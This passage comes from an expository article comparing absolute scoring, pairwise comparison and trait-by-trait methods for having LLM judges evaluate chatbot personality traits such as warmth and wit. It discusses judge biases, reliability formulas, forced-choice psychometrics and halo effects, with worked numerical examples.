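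Tripathi and colleagues also rewrote some answers to break one, two or three of the formatting rules, then made them more assertive. In direct comparisons, the assertive tone made the large judges much less accurate at picking the plain answer that followed every rule, especially when the other answer broke only one or two rules. Their accuracy hardly changed when they scored each answer separately. On MT-Bench, rewriting the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in an assertive tone moved those models well up an Elo ranking based on comparisons, but had less effect on a ranking based on scores. A developer could therefore climb a leaderboard by changing its model's tone.

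The gap between 35% and 9% probably overstates the advantage of scoring. If two answers score 6 and 4, the second has to gain more than two points before the verdict flips, and a judge that gave every answer a 6 would never flip. The tie rates are also hard to interpret. Tripathi and colleagues count identical scores as ties, but they describe the scores as averages weighted by probability, which would almost never be exactly equal. Presumably they rounded the scores, which would hide small changes.

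### Assessing each answer before comparing

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar conclusion in *The Comparative Trap*. They tested judges on ordinary pairs of answers from MT-Bench and on 319 deliberately tricky pairs from the LLMBar benchmark, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. They then asked judges to explain their reasoning, and they examined 100 explanations that had led to wrong choices on tricky pairs. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer before choosing it anyway.

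Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge write an analysis of each answer alone. The judge then reads both answers with both analyses and picks the better answer. The table shows how often each method's choices matched people's.

| Judge | Tricky pairs: scores | Tricky pairs: comparison | Tricky pairs: PREPAIR | Ordinary pairs: scores | Ordinary pairs: comparison | Ordinary pairs: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
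| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 54% | 52% | 61% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 78% | 62% | 67% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 81% | 55% | 68% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 86% | 52% | 69% | 70% |

The improvement seems to come from writing the analyses separately. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the tricky pairs was 78% with PREPAIR, but 69% when it wrote the same kind of analyses with both answers in view. In the company example, the judge would write notes on A's warmth, wit and directness before seeing anything by B. It could reuse those notes each time it compared A with a new rival.

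Scoring did better on tricky pairs and comparison did better on ordinary ones, but part of this reversal may come from how the researchers used the scores. They used probability-weighted averages for the tricky pairs but plain scores, which often tie, for the ordinary ones. When Wang and colleagues used weighted averages on MT-Bench pairs where the human judges were unanimous, the gap for GPT-4o was much smaller, at 84% for separate scores and 87% for direct comparison.

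The disadvantage of pairwise comparison on the tricky pairs also shrank, from 16 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 with GPT-4o. But better judges can still be distracted. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers with the same content, where one answer also had source labels and other signs of citation. GPT-5.5 preferred that answer in 86% of the pairs based on one set of questions.

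Comparisons can also help train a judge that will later assess items one at a time. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) reports that adding paired versions of the training examples raised a small judge's average F1, a measure of accuracy, by 2.5 points to 90.4 on single items.

### When the distractor is part of the personality

The judges in these experiments assessed formatting or general quality, for which a confident tone is irrelevant. But a company that wants a direct chatbot cares about tone. In one example from Tripathi and colleagues, the original answer described the Arctic as extremely cold for most of the year, and the assertive version began by warning that "this is no place for the faint of heart". A judge of formatting should ignore this change, but a judge of forcefulness should change its verdict and should not give both versions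 the same score.

The 35% flip rate shows that judges in direct comparisons respond to manner even when the prompt tells them to consider something else, which could be useful when manner is what they're meant to judge. The 9% flip rate for scores doesn't show that absolute scoring would miss a difference in personality, because nobody asked those judges to score personality.

A judge can still be distracted in a personality test, but what counts as a distraction depends on what the company asked for. For example, the researchers' prompt for sycophancy called for politeness, support and encouragement, which all overlap with warmth. If the company wants warmth without flattery, a judge could still give the win to the chatbot that praises every question. An evaluator has to decide in advance which features belong to the personality and which are distractors, and can't infer this from results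 about formatting.

### Robust ties and blind ties

Equal scores for A and B could mean that the judge has ignored irrelevant differences, or that it has missed real ones. The results in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) fit both explanations. Two OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. Their average scores for the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet the models usually picked a winner when comparing the answers directly. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict for that pair. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate weak or non-existent differences. But the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the scores may have been too close to the maximum to show a difference.

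Other evidence suggests that absolute scores can miss real differences. When Landesberg's judge compared pairs of answers it had scored equally, it picked the better one 79% of the time. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, adjusted a model's internal activity so that its answers about climate policy put slightly more emphasis on one value, such as social justice. Judges who compared the answers on the intended value chose the adjusted one 57% of the time, against 43% when they compared them on the other values. Absolute scores barely reflected the change, with an R² below 0.03. Emphasis on a value is not a personality trait, but the difference between A and B may be similarly small.

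An experiment that separates the two kinds of tie needs pairs that should tie and pairs that should not. Zhao and colleagues built such a test for direct comparison. Besides the pairs with equal content, they used 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a reasoning step. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of these. In a third set, the answers differed so slightly that people mostly called a tie. The researchers then told the judges, in increasingly strict terms, to ignore citations.

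The strictest instructions stopped the judges from rewarding citations in the equal pairs. But under these instructions, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer in only 2% of the cases where the other left out a step, and called nearly all the rest ties. It could still recognise plainly wrong answers, so a test with only equal pairs and obvious errors would have made it look robust.

Tripathi and colleagues' judges passed part of this test, since their scores usually fell when an answer broke formatting rules. To run this test for dry wit, an evaluator could make several versions of one 20-turn dialogue. Some would change only an irrelevant feature, such as the length of the practical advice. In others, the assistant would make dry remarks in two, four or six of its replies. A group of readers would confirm which differences people notice, and LLM judges would then assess the same pairs by both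 methods. A robust judge would rate versions as equal when only irrelevant features changed and detect the differences in wit that readers noticed, while an insensitive judge would rate the versions as equal in both cases.

Scores respond to large changes in a trait. In *PERSONA* (2026), the scores of three AI judges rose steadily as the researchers strengthened a trait inside a model, except when the model's training had already pushed the trait close to the maximum. Warmth may well be such a trait in many assistants. The usual checks of AI judges against people don't test small differences. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) checked its judge on pairs with one trait score below 20 and the other above 70, out of 100. *Steering at the Source* (2026) used pairs with one score above 80 and the other between 10 and 30.

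*APM* (2026), a benchmark of style preferences, checks its judge without human raters. The judge scores how well a response follows a style principle, then how well it avoids the same principle. If the principle is directness, a response that scores high for following it should score low for avoiding it. A judge whose two scores are unrelated across responses is probably not detecting the trait.

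### Finer scores

If coarse scores are causing the ties, evaluators can try finer scores before giving up on absolute scoring. Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) had this problem in *FATE-5*, a method for giving a chatbot a chosen Big Five profile. For each of 200 profiles, an AI judge rated the naturalness of five candidate replies from 1 to 5. The judge gave all five replies the same rating for 163 of the profiles.

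Averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, is often more accurate than taking the most likely score. Suppose a judge gives A's dialogue a 20% chance of a 3, a 50% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5. For B's dialogue, the chances are 40%, 50% and 10%. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the average is 4.1 for A and 3.7 for B. Wang and colleagues found the average more accurate in 92 of 120 tests across several models and ways of judging. An evaluator who can't see the probabilities can average repeated scores instead, as Landesberg did.

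Asking the judge to explain itself before scoring often makes the average less useful, because the explanation commits the model to one line of reasoning and most of the probability then falls on a single score. When Wang and colleagues removed the explanation, a small Llama model's accuracy with averaged separate scores rose from 73% to 79% on one benchmark. An evaluator who wants reasons can ask for them after the score.

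A longer scale does not necessarily give finer scores. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a 99-point scale instead of a 9-point one, its most likely scores tied in 20% of pairs, up from 17%. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested three scales and found that AI judges agreed with people most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10.

It may help more to describe what each point means. For dry wit, a 1 could mean no humour, a 3 an occasional dry remark, and a 5 dry humour that recurs throughout and stops when the user is upset. The descriptions give different judges the same standard, and the company can see what a score of 3.5 promises. (Example dialogues with known scores can serve the same purpose.)

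### More raters

If one judge likes A's style more than other judges do, adding conversations won't correct for it. Anand calculates the resulting limit on the reliability of scores from a single judge:

maximum reliability = σ_s² ÷ (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

Here σ_s² is the variance between systems and σ_sj² is the variance due to particular judges favouring particular systems. The number of conversations doesn't appear in the formula. With six current judge models and a generic scale from 0 to 5, the maximum was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the set of questions.

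Better instructions can reduce the number of judges needed. In a test with a wider group of judges, Anand replaced the generic instructions with MT-Bench's own prompt, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers for some questions. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Anand made all three changes at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Personality has no reference answers, so that change would not be available for judging it.

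Anand's results for direct comparison are a serious challenge to absolute scoring. When four judges compared 11 systems with a fixed baseline, the reliability of a single judge reached 0.986, so one judge was enough. The test was small and some systems were much weaker than others, but the figure stayed above 0.95 without the oldest models. However, reliability here means that judges agree about the systems, not that they are right. If every judge rewards an assertive tone, they will agree closely on a wrong ranking.

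The human ratings in *FATE-5* show how much extra raters can help. Cho and colleagues had 59 crowdworkers rate 50 ten-turn dialogues, about twenty workers for each. Individual workers agreed only moderately on naturalness (an alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement). If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

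With an r of 0.45, five raters give a reliability of 0.80 and twenty give 0.94, which matches what Cho and colleagues measured. The workers' average ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the AI judges. Absolute scores of whole dialogues can therefore be consistent among people and correlate closely with those of AI judges.

But naturalness is not a personality trait. For personality, Cho and colleagues asked raters which of the two speakers in a dialogue showed more of a trait, so the 0.84 is not evidence about scoring warmth or wit. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and AI judges rated traits in individual responses, and the correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Agreement also depends on who the human raters are. In Narayanan's *Agreement With Humans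 Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with experts' scores and 0.03 to 0.07 with crowdworkers' scores.

The *FATE-5* dialogues were also unusually easy to tell apart, because they came from five methods of controlling personality, one of which often produced unnatural text. People rated that method 20 out of 100 for naturalness on average, and the most natural method 74. Two competent chatbots would differ far less, so the correlation would probably be lower.

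Human and AI scores can have a correlation of 0.84 and still differ in level. The AI judges rated a larger set of dialogues from the same five methods, and their averages were 18 to 39 points below the human averages. If a company had required a naturalness score of 60 before release, three of the five methods would have passed with human raters and none with the AI judges.

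## The case for comparing on one named trait at a time

Supporters of trait comparison would still have judges compare two conversations, but would ask which shows more of a named trait, such as dry wit, instead of which is better. They argue that this measures personality rather than how much the judge likes a conversation. A judge who finds dry wit tiresome may prefer conversation B and still notice that A is drier. If the company asked for a dry-witted chatbot, the judge's preference would count against A for having the requested trait, whereas a trait comparison would record that A is drier.

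Rankings on a single quality can differ a lot from overall rankings. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o to infer the reasons behind 18,319 votes on Chatbot Arena. They calculated a separate Elo rating for each kind of reason, using only the votes GPT-4o attributed to it. GPT-4 was the best model overall but came third for conciseness, where GPT-3.5 came first. Google's PaLM 2 was sixth overall and fourteenth for conciseness. But people had voted for the better answer overall, so a concise answer that lost because it was wrong got no credit for being concise. Asking directly which answer is more concise avoids this problem.

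### How Feedback Forensics works

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) presents an open-source toolkit that compares responses on one trait at a time. It covers 40 traits, from humour, friendliness and politeness to the use of bold text. An LLM judge reads two responses to the same prompt, usually from different models, and picks the one that shows more of a given trait. It can also answer "both" or "neither".

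The toolkit then checks how often the judge's choices match a second set of choices about the same pairs. To find out which traits people reward, the second set is people's votes for the better response. To find out which traits a particular model shows, the second set picks that model's response every time. The calculation has three parts:

relevance = pairs in which the judge picks one response ÷ all pairs

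κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

strength = κ × relevance

κ is Cohen's kappa, p_o is the share of relevant pairs in which the two sets of choices agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. The toolkit shuffles the order of the responses the judge sees, so p_e is 0.5. Strength runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the trait does not help predict the second set of choices.

Suppose the judge compares 500 pairs of replies from A and B, and finds A warmer in 240, B warmer in 160 and no difference in 100. Relevance is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. The judge picks A in 60% of the relevant pairs, so κ is (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. The strength of warmth in A is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. This strength is a win rate on a different scale. If ties count as half a win, A's win rate for warmth is 58%, and doubling that and subtracting 1 also gives 0.16.

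Findeis and colleagues compare responses instead of scoring them because it may be easier to say which of two is friendlier than to give friendliness scores that stay consistent across a dataset.

### What votes for the better response reward

When Findeis and colleagues applied the toolkit to 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, the traits most strongly associated with people's votes were structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11). The two responses differed in structure in 7,082 of the conversations, so a strength of 0.17 means that people chose the more structured response in about 62% of those.

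In another dataset, where several groups judged the same responses, verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 in human experts' choices, 0.37 in non-experts' and 0.38 in GPT-4 Turbo's. These are correlations, and people may have chosen long responses for their content. Still, they suggest that a vote for the better response is often a vote for something other than personality. Preferences about tone also vary with the subject. In conversations about controversial topics, people tended to prefer politer and less casual responses, a pattern not found on Chatbot Arena.

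Multiplying by relevance stops rare traits from dominating the results. People preferred the more offensive response in about 87% of the Arena pairs that differed in offensiveness, but only 70 of the 10,000 pairs did, so the trait's strength was just 0.005. The same multiplication could hide dry wit, because most single replies contain no joke. Comparing whole dialogues should help, since a chatbot has more chances to be funny in 20 turns than in one.

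### Two versions of one model

The clearest result concerns Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model, released in April 2025. An experimental version was on Chatbot Arena at about the same time, and users noticed that the two behaved differently. Findeis and colleagues had no access to the Arena version, but the site had published many of its responses. They gave the same prompts to the public version and had the judge compare the two sets of responses.

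The Arena version was more verbose (a strength of 0.97), used more bold and italic text (0.96) and was more enthusiastic (0.95). A strength of 0.95 corresponds to a win rate of 97.5%. The Arena version also used less formal language (−0.37). These figures describe how the two versions differed, while an overall win rate would have shown only which one people preferred.

The wording of a trait also affects its score. "More concise" should be the opposite of "more verbose", but its strength was −0.75, not −0.97, perhaps because the judge was more willing to call neither response concise. Naming one trait also doesn't guarantee that the judge considers only that trait. When verbosity, bold text and enthusiasm all score about the same, it is hard to know whether the judge detected three differences or let one obvious difference influence its other answers.

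### Checking the judge

Findeis and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in two ways. First, two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs on ten traits without seeing the judge's answers. When both the judge and the researchers thought a trait applied, they picked the same response 88% of the time, averaged across the traits. The two researchers agreed with each other equally often. The judge and the researchers agreed less often, 80% of the time, on whether a trait applied at all. The ten traits included politeness and confidence but not humour or friendliness, and some of the averages rest on only a few pairs.

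They also had a judge from another company, Claude Haiku 4.5, repeat the comparisons of ten recent models with GPT-4o on all 40 traits. The two judges ranked the models similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.83, but they often disagreed about the size of a difference, particularly for traits of manner. The table shows the results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Chat.

| Trait, compared with GPT-4o | Strength with Gemini as judge | Strength with Claude as judge |
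|---|---|---|
| More verbose | −0.58 | −0.68 |
| More bold and italic text | −0.43 | −0.54 |
| More casual language | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| More humour | 0.03 | 0.46 |

GPT-5.3-Chat is rated about as funny as GPT-4o when Gemini is the judge, but it wins 73% of humour comparisons when Claude is. Occasionally the direction of the difference also depended on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored as politer than GPT-4o with Gemini as the judge (0.47) but less polite with Claude (−0.22). Findeis and colleagues advise confirming any difference on a single trait with a judge from another model family. For warmth and wit, a company would also need to check whether either judge's ratings match people's.

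### Ranking the traits of one model

An evaluator can also have a model choose between traits. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to adopt personas such as sarcastic, poetic and loving. They wanted to measure how training changed each model's character without relying on its self-description. In each trial, they gave the model two traits drawn at random from a list of 144, such as "warm" and "blunt", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's message, and an LLM judge decided which trait it had chosen.

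Each decision counts as a win for one trait and a loss for the other, and the standard Elo method updates both ratings after each one. A win raises a trait's rating by K × (1 − E) and a loss lowers it by K × E, where E is the trait's chance of winning given the gap between the two ratings, and K is a constant that sets the step size. The other trait's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. For example, a trait rated 1100 has a 76% chance of beating one rated 900, so a loss lowers its rating about three times as much as a win raises it. Maiya and colleagues used 25,000 judged responses for each set of ratings, so each trait appeared in about 350 comparisons.

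Before training, the three models had different preferences. Qwen 2.5 tended to be methodical and formal, while Gemma 3 was excitable and even anxious. The average rank correlation between the models' lists of traits was 0.44, where 1 would mean that all three ranked the traits identically. After training on the loving persona, it rose to 0.87. The ratings also spread further apart, as the models favoured some traits over others more consistently.

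This is good evidence that the training pushed three different models towards a similar character. But the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the example responses used to teach the models their personas, so it may have been especially good at recognising the loving persona as it had written it. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity and recommend repeating the work with human raters and other judges.

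Feedback Forensics ranks responses on one trait, so it can show that chatbot A is warmer than chatbot B. Open Character Training instead ranks traits within one model, so it can show that A would rather be warm than blunt. Suppose A's true scores for warmth, wit and directness are 5, 4 and 3, and B's are 3, 2 and 1. The traits are in the same order and the same distance apart in both chatbots, so each trait's Elo rating could be the same in both, although A shows much more of all three.

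A rise in one trait can also make another appear to fall. Maiya and colleagues found that training on a persona suppressed traits that conflict with it, such as arrogance in the loving models. The fall of these traits rather than unrelated ones is informative. But in an Elo system, every point one trait gains comes from another, so some ratings had to fall even if the models expressed no trait less than before.

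### Forced choice in human personality tests

Psychologists have long known about this limit from forced-choice questionnaires. *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2011) gives an example in which people rank four statements by how well each describes them. The statements are about relaxing easily, being careful over detail, enjoying work with others and setting high standards, and each reflects a different trait. Because people have to rank the statements, they can't agree with all of them, which removes the bias of people who tend to say yes to any statement.

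The traditional scoring method gives the top statement the most points and adds up the points for each trait. If the ranks in a block of four are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, everyone gets 10 points per block and 200 points over 20 blocks. These scores are ipsative, meaning each is relative to the same person's other scores. They can show that someone is more careful than sociable, but not whether that person is more careful than a colleague. The fixed total also means that nobody can score above average on every trait.

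Ipsative scores distort the relationships between traits too. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, an analysis of one forced-choice test, notes that the average correlation between k ipsative scales is −1 ÷ (k − 1), which is −0.5 for three traits. If the company scored many chatbots this way on warmth, wit and directness, it might conclude that warmth makes a chatbot less direct, even if the two traits usually rise together.

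### The Thurstonian remedy

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares keep the forced-choice format but replace the scoring. They first break each ranking into pairs, so that a ranking of four statements becomes six choices. Then they apply Thurstone's idea that people choose whichever item has the higher value to them at that moment. The value of statement i to a person is:

t_i = μ_i + λ_i × η_a + ε_i

Here μ_i is the statement's average appeal, η_a is the person's level on the trait it reflects, λ_i is how strongly it reflects that trait, and ε_i is random variation with variance ψ_i². If statement k reflects trait b, the probability of choosing i over k is:

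P(i over k) = Φ((μ_i − μ_k + λ_i × η_a − λ_k × η_b) ÷ √(ψ_i² + ψ_k²))

The function Φ converts a value into a probability using the normal distribution. A program finds the trait levels that best explain all of a person's choices, together with the properties of the statements.

The formula also explains why only some questionnaires can measure absolute trait levels. If two equally appealing statements, "I enjoy working with others" and "I keep my paperwork in order", each have a λ of 0.8 and a ψ² of 0.36, someone with average sociability and orderliness has a 50% chance of choosing either. So does someone one standard deviation above average on both traits, because the two advantages cancel out. If the second statement is replaced with "I struggle to organize my paperwork", which has a λ of −0.8, the average person still chooses each statement half the time, but the person who is high on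 both traits chooses the one about working with others 97% of the time. The first pair measures the difference between the two trait levels and the second measures their sum, so the model can estimate each level when a questionnaire includes both kinds of pair.

Jansen and Schulze (2023), in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models*, review this work and think such methods make it possible to compare people. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, are more sceptical. Employers often use forced choice because it makes faking harder, but an applicant can easily see that admitting to messy paperwork is a bad idea. Tests that must resist faking therefore need statements that are all keyed in the same direction. In simulations of such tests, the scores stayed partly ipsative even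 with 30 traits.

An evaluator of chatbots can usually show the judge A and B together and ask which is warmer. Psychologists can't do this with an ordinary questionnaire, because each test-taker describes only themselves. To find out whether either chatbot is warm enough, the evaluator could compare both with a reference dialogue that readers have agreed just meets the standard. A harder method is to include reversed statements, which describe the lack of a trait, and ask the judge, for example, whether "is warm" or "avoids giving opinions" describes the assistant better. The judge has less reason than a job applicant to pick the more flattering description, but might still do so if they like the assistant.

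### A rating for each trait

With more than two dialogues, an evaluator can turn trait comparisons into a separate Bradley–Terry rating for each trait. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) does this as part of a method for explaining people's choices. A language model first suggests reasons why someone might prefer one option to another, then condenses them into 10 or 15 dimensions. For AI responses, these include conciseness, emotional resonance, creativity and formality.

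An LLM judge then makes about 30 comparisons per option on each dimension. Each time, it says which of two options shows more of the quality, or that the difference is negligible. It sees each pair in both orders, and the researchers keep only the verdicts that stay the same. They fit the Bradley–Terry model to each dimension separately, counting a negligible difference as a tie. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried having the judge score each option from 0 to 5, but say that comparisons consistently gave better ratings and were less affected by drifting standards.

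The method requires many more judgments than absolute scoring. If the company has 50 dialogues with each chatbot, 30 comparisons per dialogue come to about 3,000 judgments for each trait, or 9,000 for warmth, wit and directness. Scoring the same dialogues once on each trait takes 300 judgments.

Discarding inconsistent verdicts can also exaggerate differences, because a judge's verdict is most likely to change with the order when the two options are close. Suppose the judge picks A as warmer in both orders for 45 pairs, picks B in both orders for 25, and gives a verdict that changes with the order for 30. Discarding those 30 gives A a win rate of 64%, or a lead of 102 Elo points. Counting them as ties, as Zheng and colleagues did, gives 60%, or 70 points.

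There is some evidence that the dimensions are useful. In experiments with about 900 people, they helped predict choices between films and between responses to moral dilemmas. Predictions were 7 to 8 percentage points more accurate than with the same number of random dimensions. The experiments did not cover AI responses or test whether people would agree with the judge's rating on any one dimension.

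### What gets lost between the traits

A list of traits describes only part of how two responses differ. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' analysis, the 15 dimensions for AI responses captured just 6% of the variation between them, as measured by a model that represents a text's meaning as numbers. For films, ten dimensions captured about 15%. Much of the missing variation must be subject matter, since a recipe and a poem differ in more than personality, so the 6% doesn't mean the list misses 94% of a chatbot's character.

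Overlap between the traits is a more direct problem. On a scale where 1 means a trait is unrelated to the others, the average was 0.54 for AI responses and at least 0.84 in the other three domains. The list for AI responses includes conciseness, clarity and efficiency, and a chatbot that gives short answers could easily win on all three. A company that added up these wins would count one difference several times.

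A trait's name can also mean different things in different conversations. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that when the topic was computing, a preference for concise answers was often a preference for compact code. Similarly, warmth might mean reassurance when the user is worried about moving to a new city, and shared excitement when the user finds a flat. Two judges could both answer "Which is warmer?" sensibly and choose different chatbots. A short description of the trait, with examples from the kind of conversation being tested, would reduce this ambiguity.

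More of a trait is not always better. A judge asked which assistant is drier should choose the one that jokes in every reply, even if the company wanted an occasional dry remark. In an extreme example, Maiya and colleagues made a model sarcastic by adjusting its internal activity, and it answered a question about vaccines with a rant in capital letters that was sarcastic but barely coherent. When a judge chose the more coherent response, models trained on a persona beat those adjusted in this way 78% to 94% of the time. To catch such excess, the evaluator could describe the intended amount of wit and ask which assistant comes closer to it.

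Even from that question, the evaluator learns little about how the traits fit together. A and B could tie on warmth, wit and directness while A seems like one consistent character and B switches abruptly between comforting the user and making jokes. The evaluator has to ask about the personality as a whole, as well as each trait, to detect this difference.

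## The case for combining overall preference with ratings on separate dimensions

An evaluator can also ask judges both which conversation is better overall and how each one rates on warmth, wit and directness. The overall choice can take in how the traits fit together. The ratings help explain that choice and, if they come from an absolute scale, show whether the winner is warm enough. The evaluator can then check the two results against each other. If judges prefer A but rate B higher on all three traits, the list of traits may be missing something, or a bias may have affected the choice or the ratings.

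*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) gives some support for this from art. Five experts scored the same paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. In 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and quality, the experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons. But each ranking had its own arbitrary units, so it couldn't show whether the best painting in one category was as good as the best in another. (Smith and colleagues' mixed protocol has the same limit, because it combines two kinds of comparison.)

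### Reporting both results

The simplest way to combine the methods is to run both and publish both results. Paech's *EQ-Bench 3* (2025), a benchmark of emotional intelligence, does this. It has a chatbot role-play situations such as a parenting problem or a conflict at work, and analyse other people's conversations. In the rubric pass, an LLM judge, by default Claude Sonnet 3.7, scores each scenario on several criteria. In the pairwise pass, it compares two chatbots' transcripts of the same scenario and decides which is better, and by how much, on each of eight criteria, including empathy, social dexterity and "overall EQ". A program turns these margins into an Elo-style rating.

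Paech describes the pairwise rating as much better at telling chatbots apart, especially near the top of the range. Judging costs about $10 to $20 for the pairwise rating and $1.50 for one run of the rubric, so a team already paying for comparisons can add rubric ratings for another 8% to 15%.

The sample output in the project's documentation shows how the results complement each other. One Mistral model has a rubric score of 83.7 out of 100 and a rating of 1273, while another has 76.8 and 1127. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 146 points means a win rate of about 70%. The rubric scores add that the judge thought both models were fairly good. (This is only a demonstration, and the judge was the higher-scoring model itself.)

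The pairwise pass shortens the transcripts to reduce the influence of length, while the rubric pass normally uses them whole. If A made its best joke near the end, only the rubric judge might see it, and the results could conflict for that reason alone.

Emotional intelligence differs from personality expression, since a chatbot can handle a quarrel skilfully in almost any tone. The EQ-Bench leaderboard shows scores from 0 to 10 for traits such as warm, assertive and humanlike, but these scores don't count towards the Elo rating. This arrangement would also suit a personality test, because more of a trait is not always better.

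*HUMAINE* (2025) collected both an overall choice and verdicts on separate dimensions. More than 20,000 participants in the US and the UK each talked to two unnamed chatbots for at least three turns. The chatbots replied in parallel because, as *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) explains, separate conversations could have become too different to compare. Participants chose the better chatbot for task performance, conversational flow, communication style and trustworthiness, and then chose an overall winner. They gave few ties overall but many on trust, which may have been irrelevant to many of the conversations.

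HUMAINE's question about communication style covered clarity and the amount of detail as well as tone and personality, so a chatbot could win on it without having more personality. Every question was also a comparison, so the answers can help explain why people preferred one chatbot but can't show how well either did on its own.

Absolute ratings need checking against human ratings, as Huang and Zhou's results showed. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score 977 Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1000. Each judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the judges' averages differed by up to 219 points. Correcting each judge's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Before the correction, with a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, going by the human scores.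 The correction cut this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%.

Scores can also shift when a developer updates the judge. Moving from one version of Claude Sonnet to the next lowered the essay scores by 133 points. A company tracking its chatbot's warmth over time could mistake such a shift for a change in the chatbot. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect the version change in four of the five cases that Sunkavalli studied.

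### The halo effect

When one judge gives every rating, their general impression of the assistant can influence all of them. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes a later definition, "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". A judge who enjoys assistant A's jokes may also rate A as warmer and more direct, in which case the ratings repeat the judge's overall preference and don't help explain it.

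People are prone to this. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators rated some answers that a model had written to a different question. These answers deserved low marks for relevance, but the mismatch was no reason to mark them down for qualities that don't depend on the question. The annotators did so for some of these qualities anyway, probably because a bad first impression affected the rest of their ratings.

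AI judges show a similar pattern. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), LLM judges gave an overall preference and separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the models they judged, style scores correlated perfectly with overall scores, while conciseness scores correlated only weakly. We can't tell from the correlation whether the judges based their overall preference on style or let that preference decide their verdict on style.

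Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation remaining between a judge's separate scores after a statistical model accounts for the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of each criterion. When six of the cheaper judges scored all five criteria in one call, the median correlation was 0.31. It fell to 0.16 when they scored each criterion in a separate call. A company that rated warmth, wit and directness separately would need three calls for each dialogue instead of one, which seems worthwhile for ratings that are easier to tell apart.

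Using people instead of AI judges wouldn't necessarily reduce halo. On two sets of English essays, where people and AI judges had rated the same traits, one of the two human raters showed at least as much halo as any AI judge. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether people or AI judges are worse, because the results depend heavily on how the comparison is set up.

Separate calls can't remove halo completely, because the judge still reads the whole conversation each time. Not every correlation between ratings is an error, since warmer chatbots may really be funnier. One test for halo is to cut a few dry remarks about something neutral, such as the removal van, from A's dialogue and leave the rest unchanged. If the rating for directness changes, halo is the likely reason. Using different judges for the overall choice and the ratings also helps, because one judge's liking for A can't then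 produce both.

### Explaining the choice with a regression

With enough pairs of conversations, an evaluator can estimate how much each dimension contributes to the overall choice. The usual tool is a logistic regression:

logit P(A beats B) = w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + w₃ × d₃ + remainder

Each d is A's score minus B's score on one dimension, and each w is that dimension's weight. The logit of a probability p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which equals the gap in strength in the Bradley–Terry model. Each pair of conversations gives one set of score differences and one choice, and a program finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

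Suppose the weights are 0.8 for warmth, 0.3 for wit and 0.5 for directness. With a weight of 0.8, a one-point lead in warmth multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.2. The table shows A's average lead on each dimension.

| Dimension | Weight | A's lead in points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.8 | +0.4 | +0.32 |
| Wit | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Directness | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.05 |
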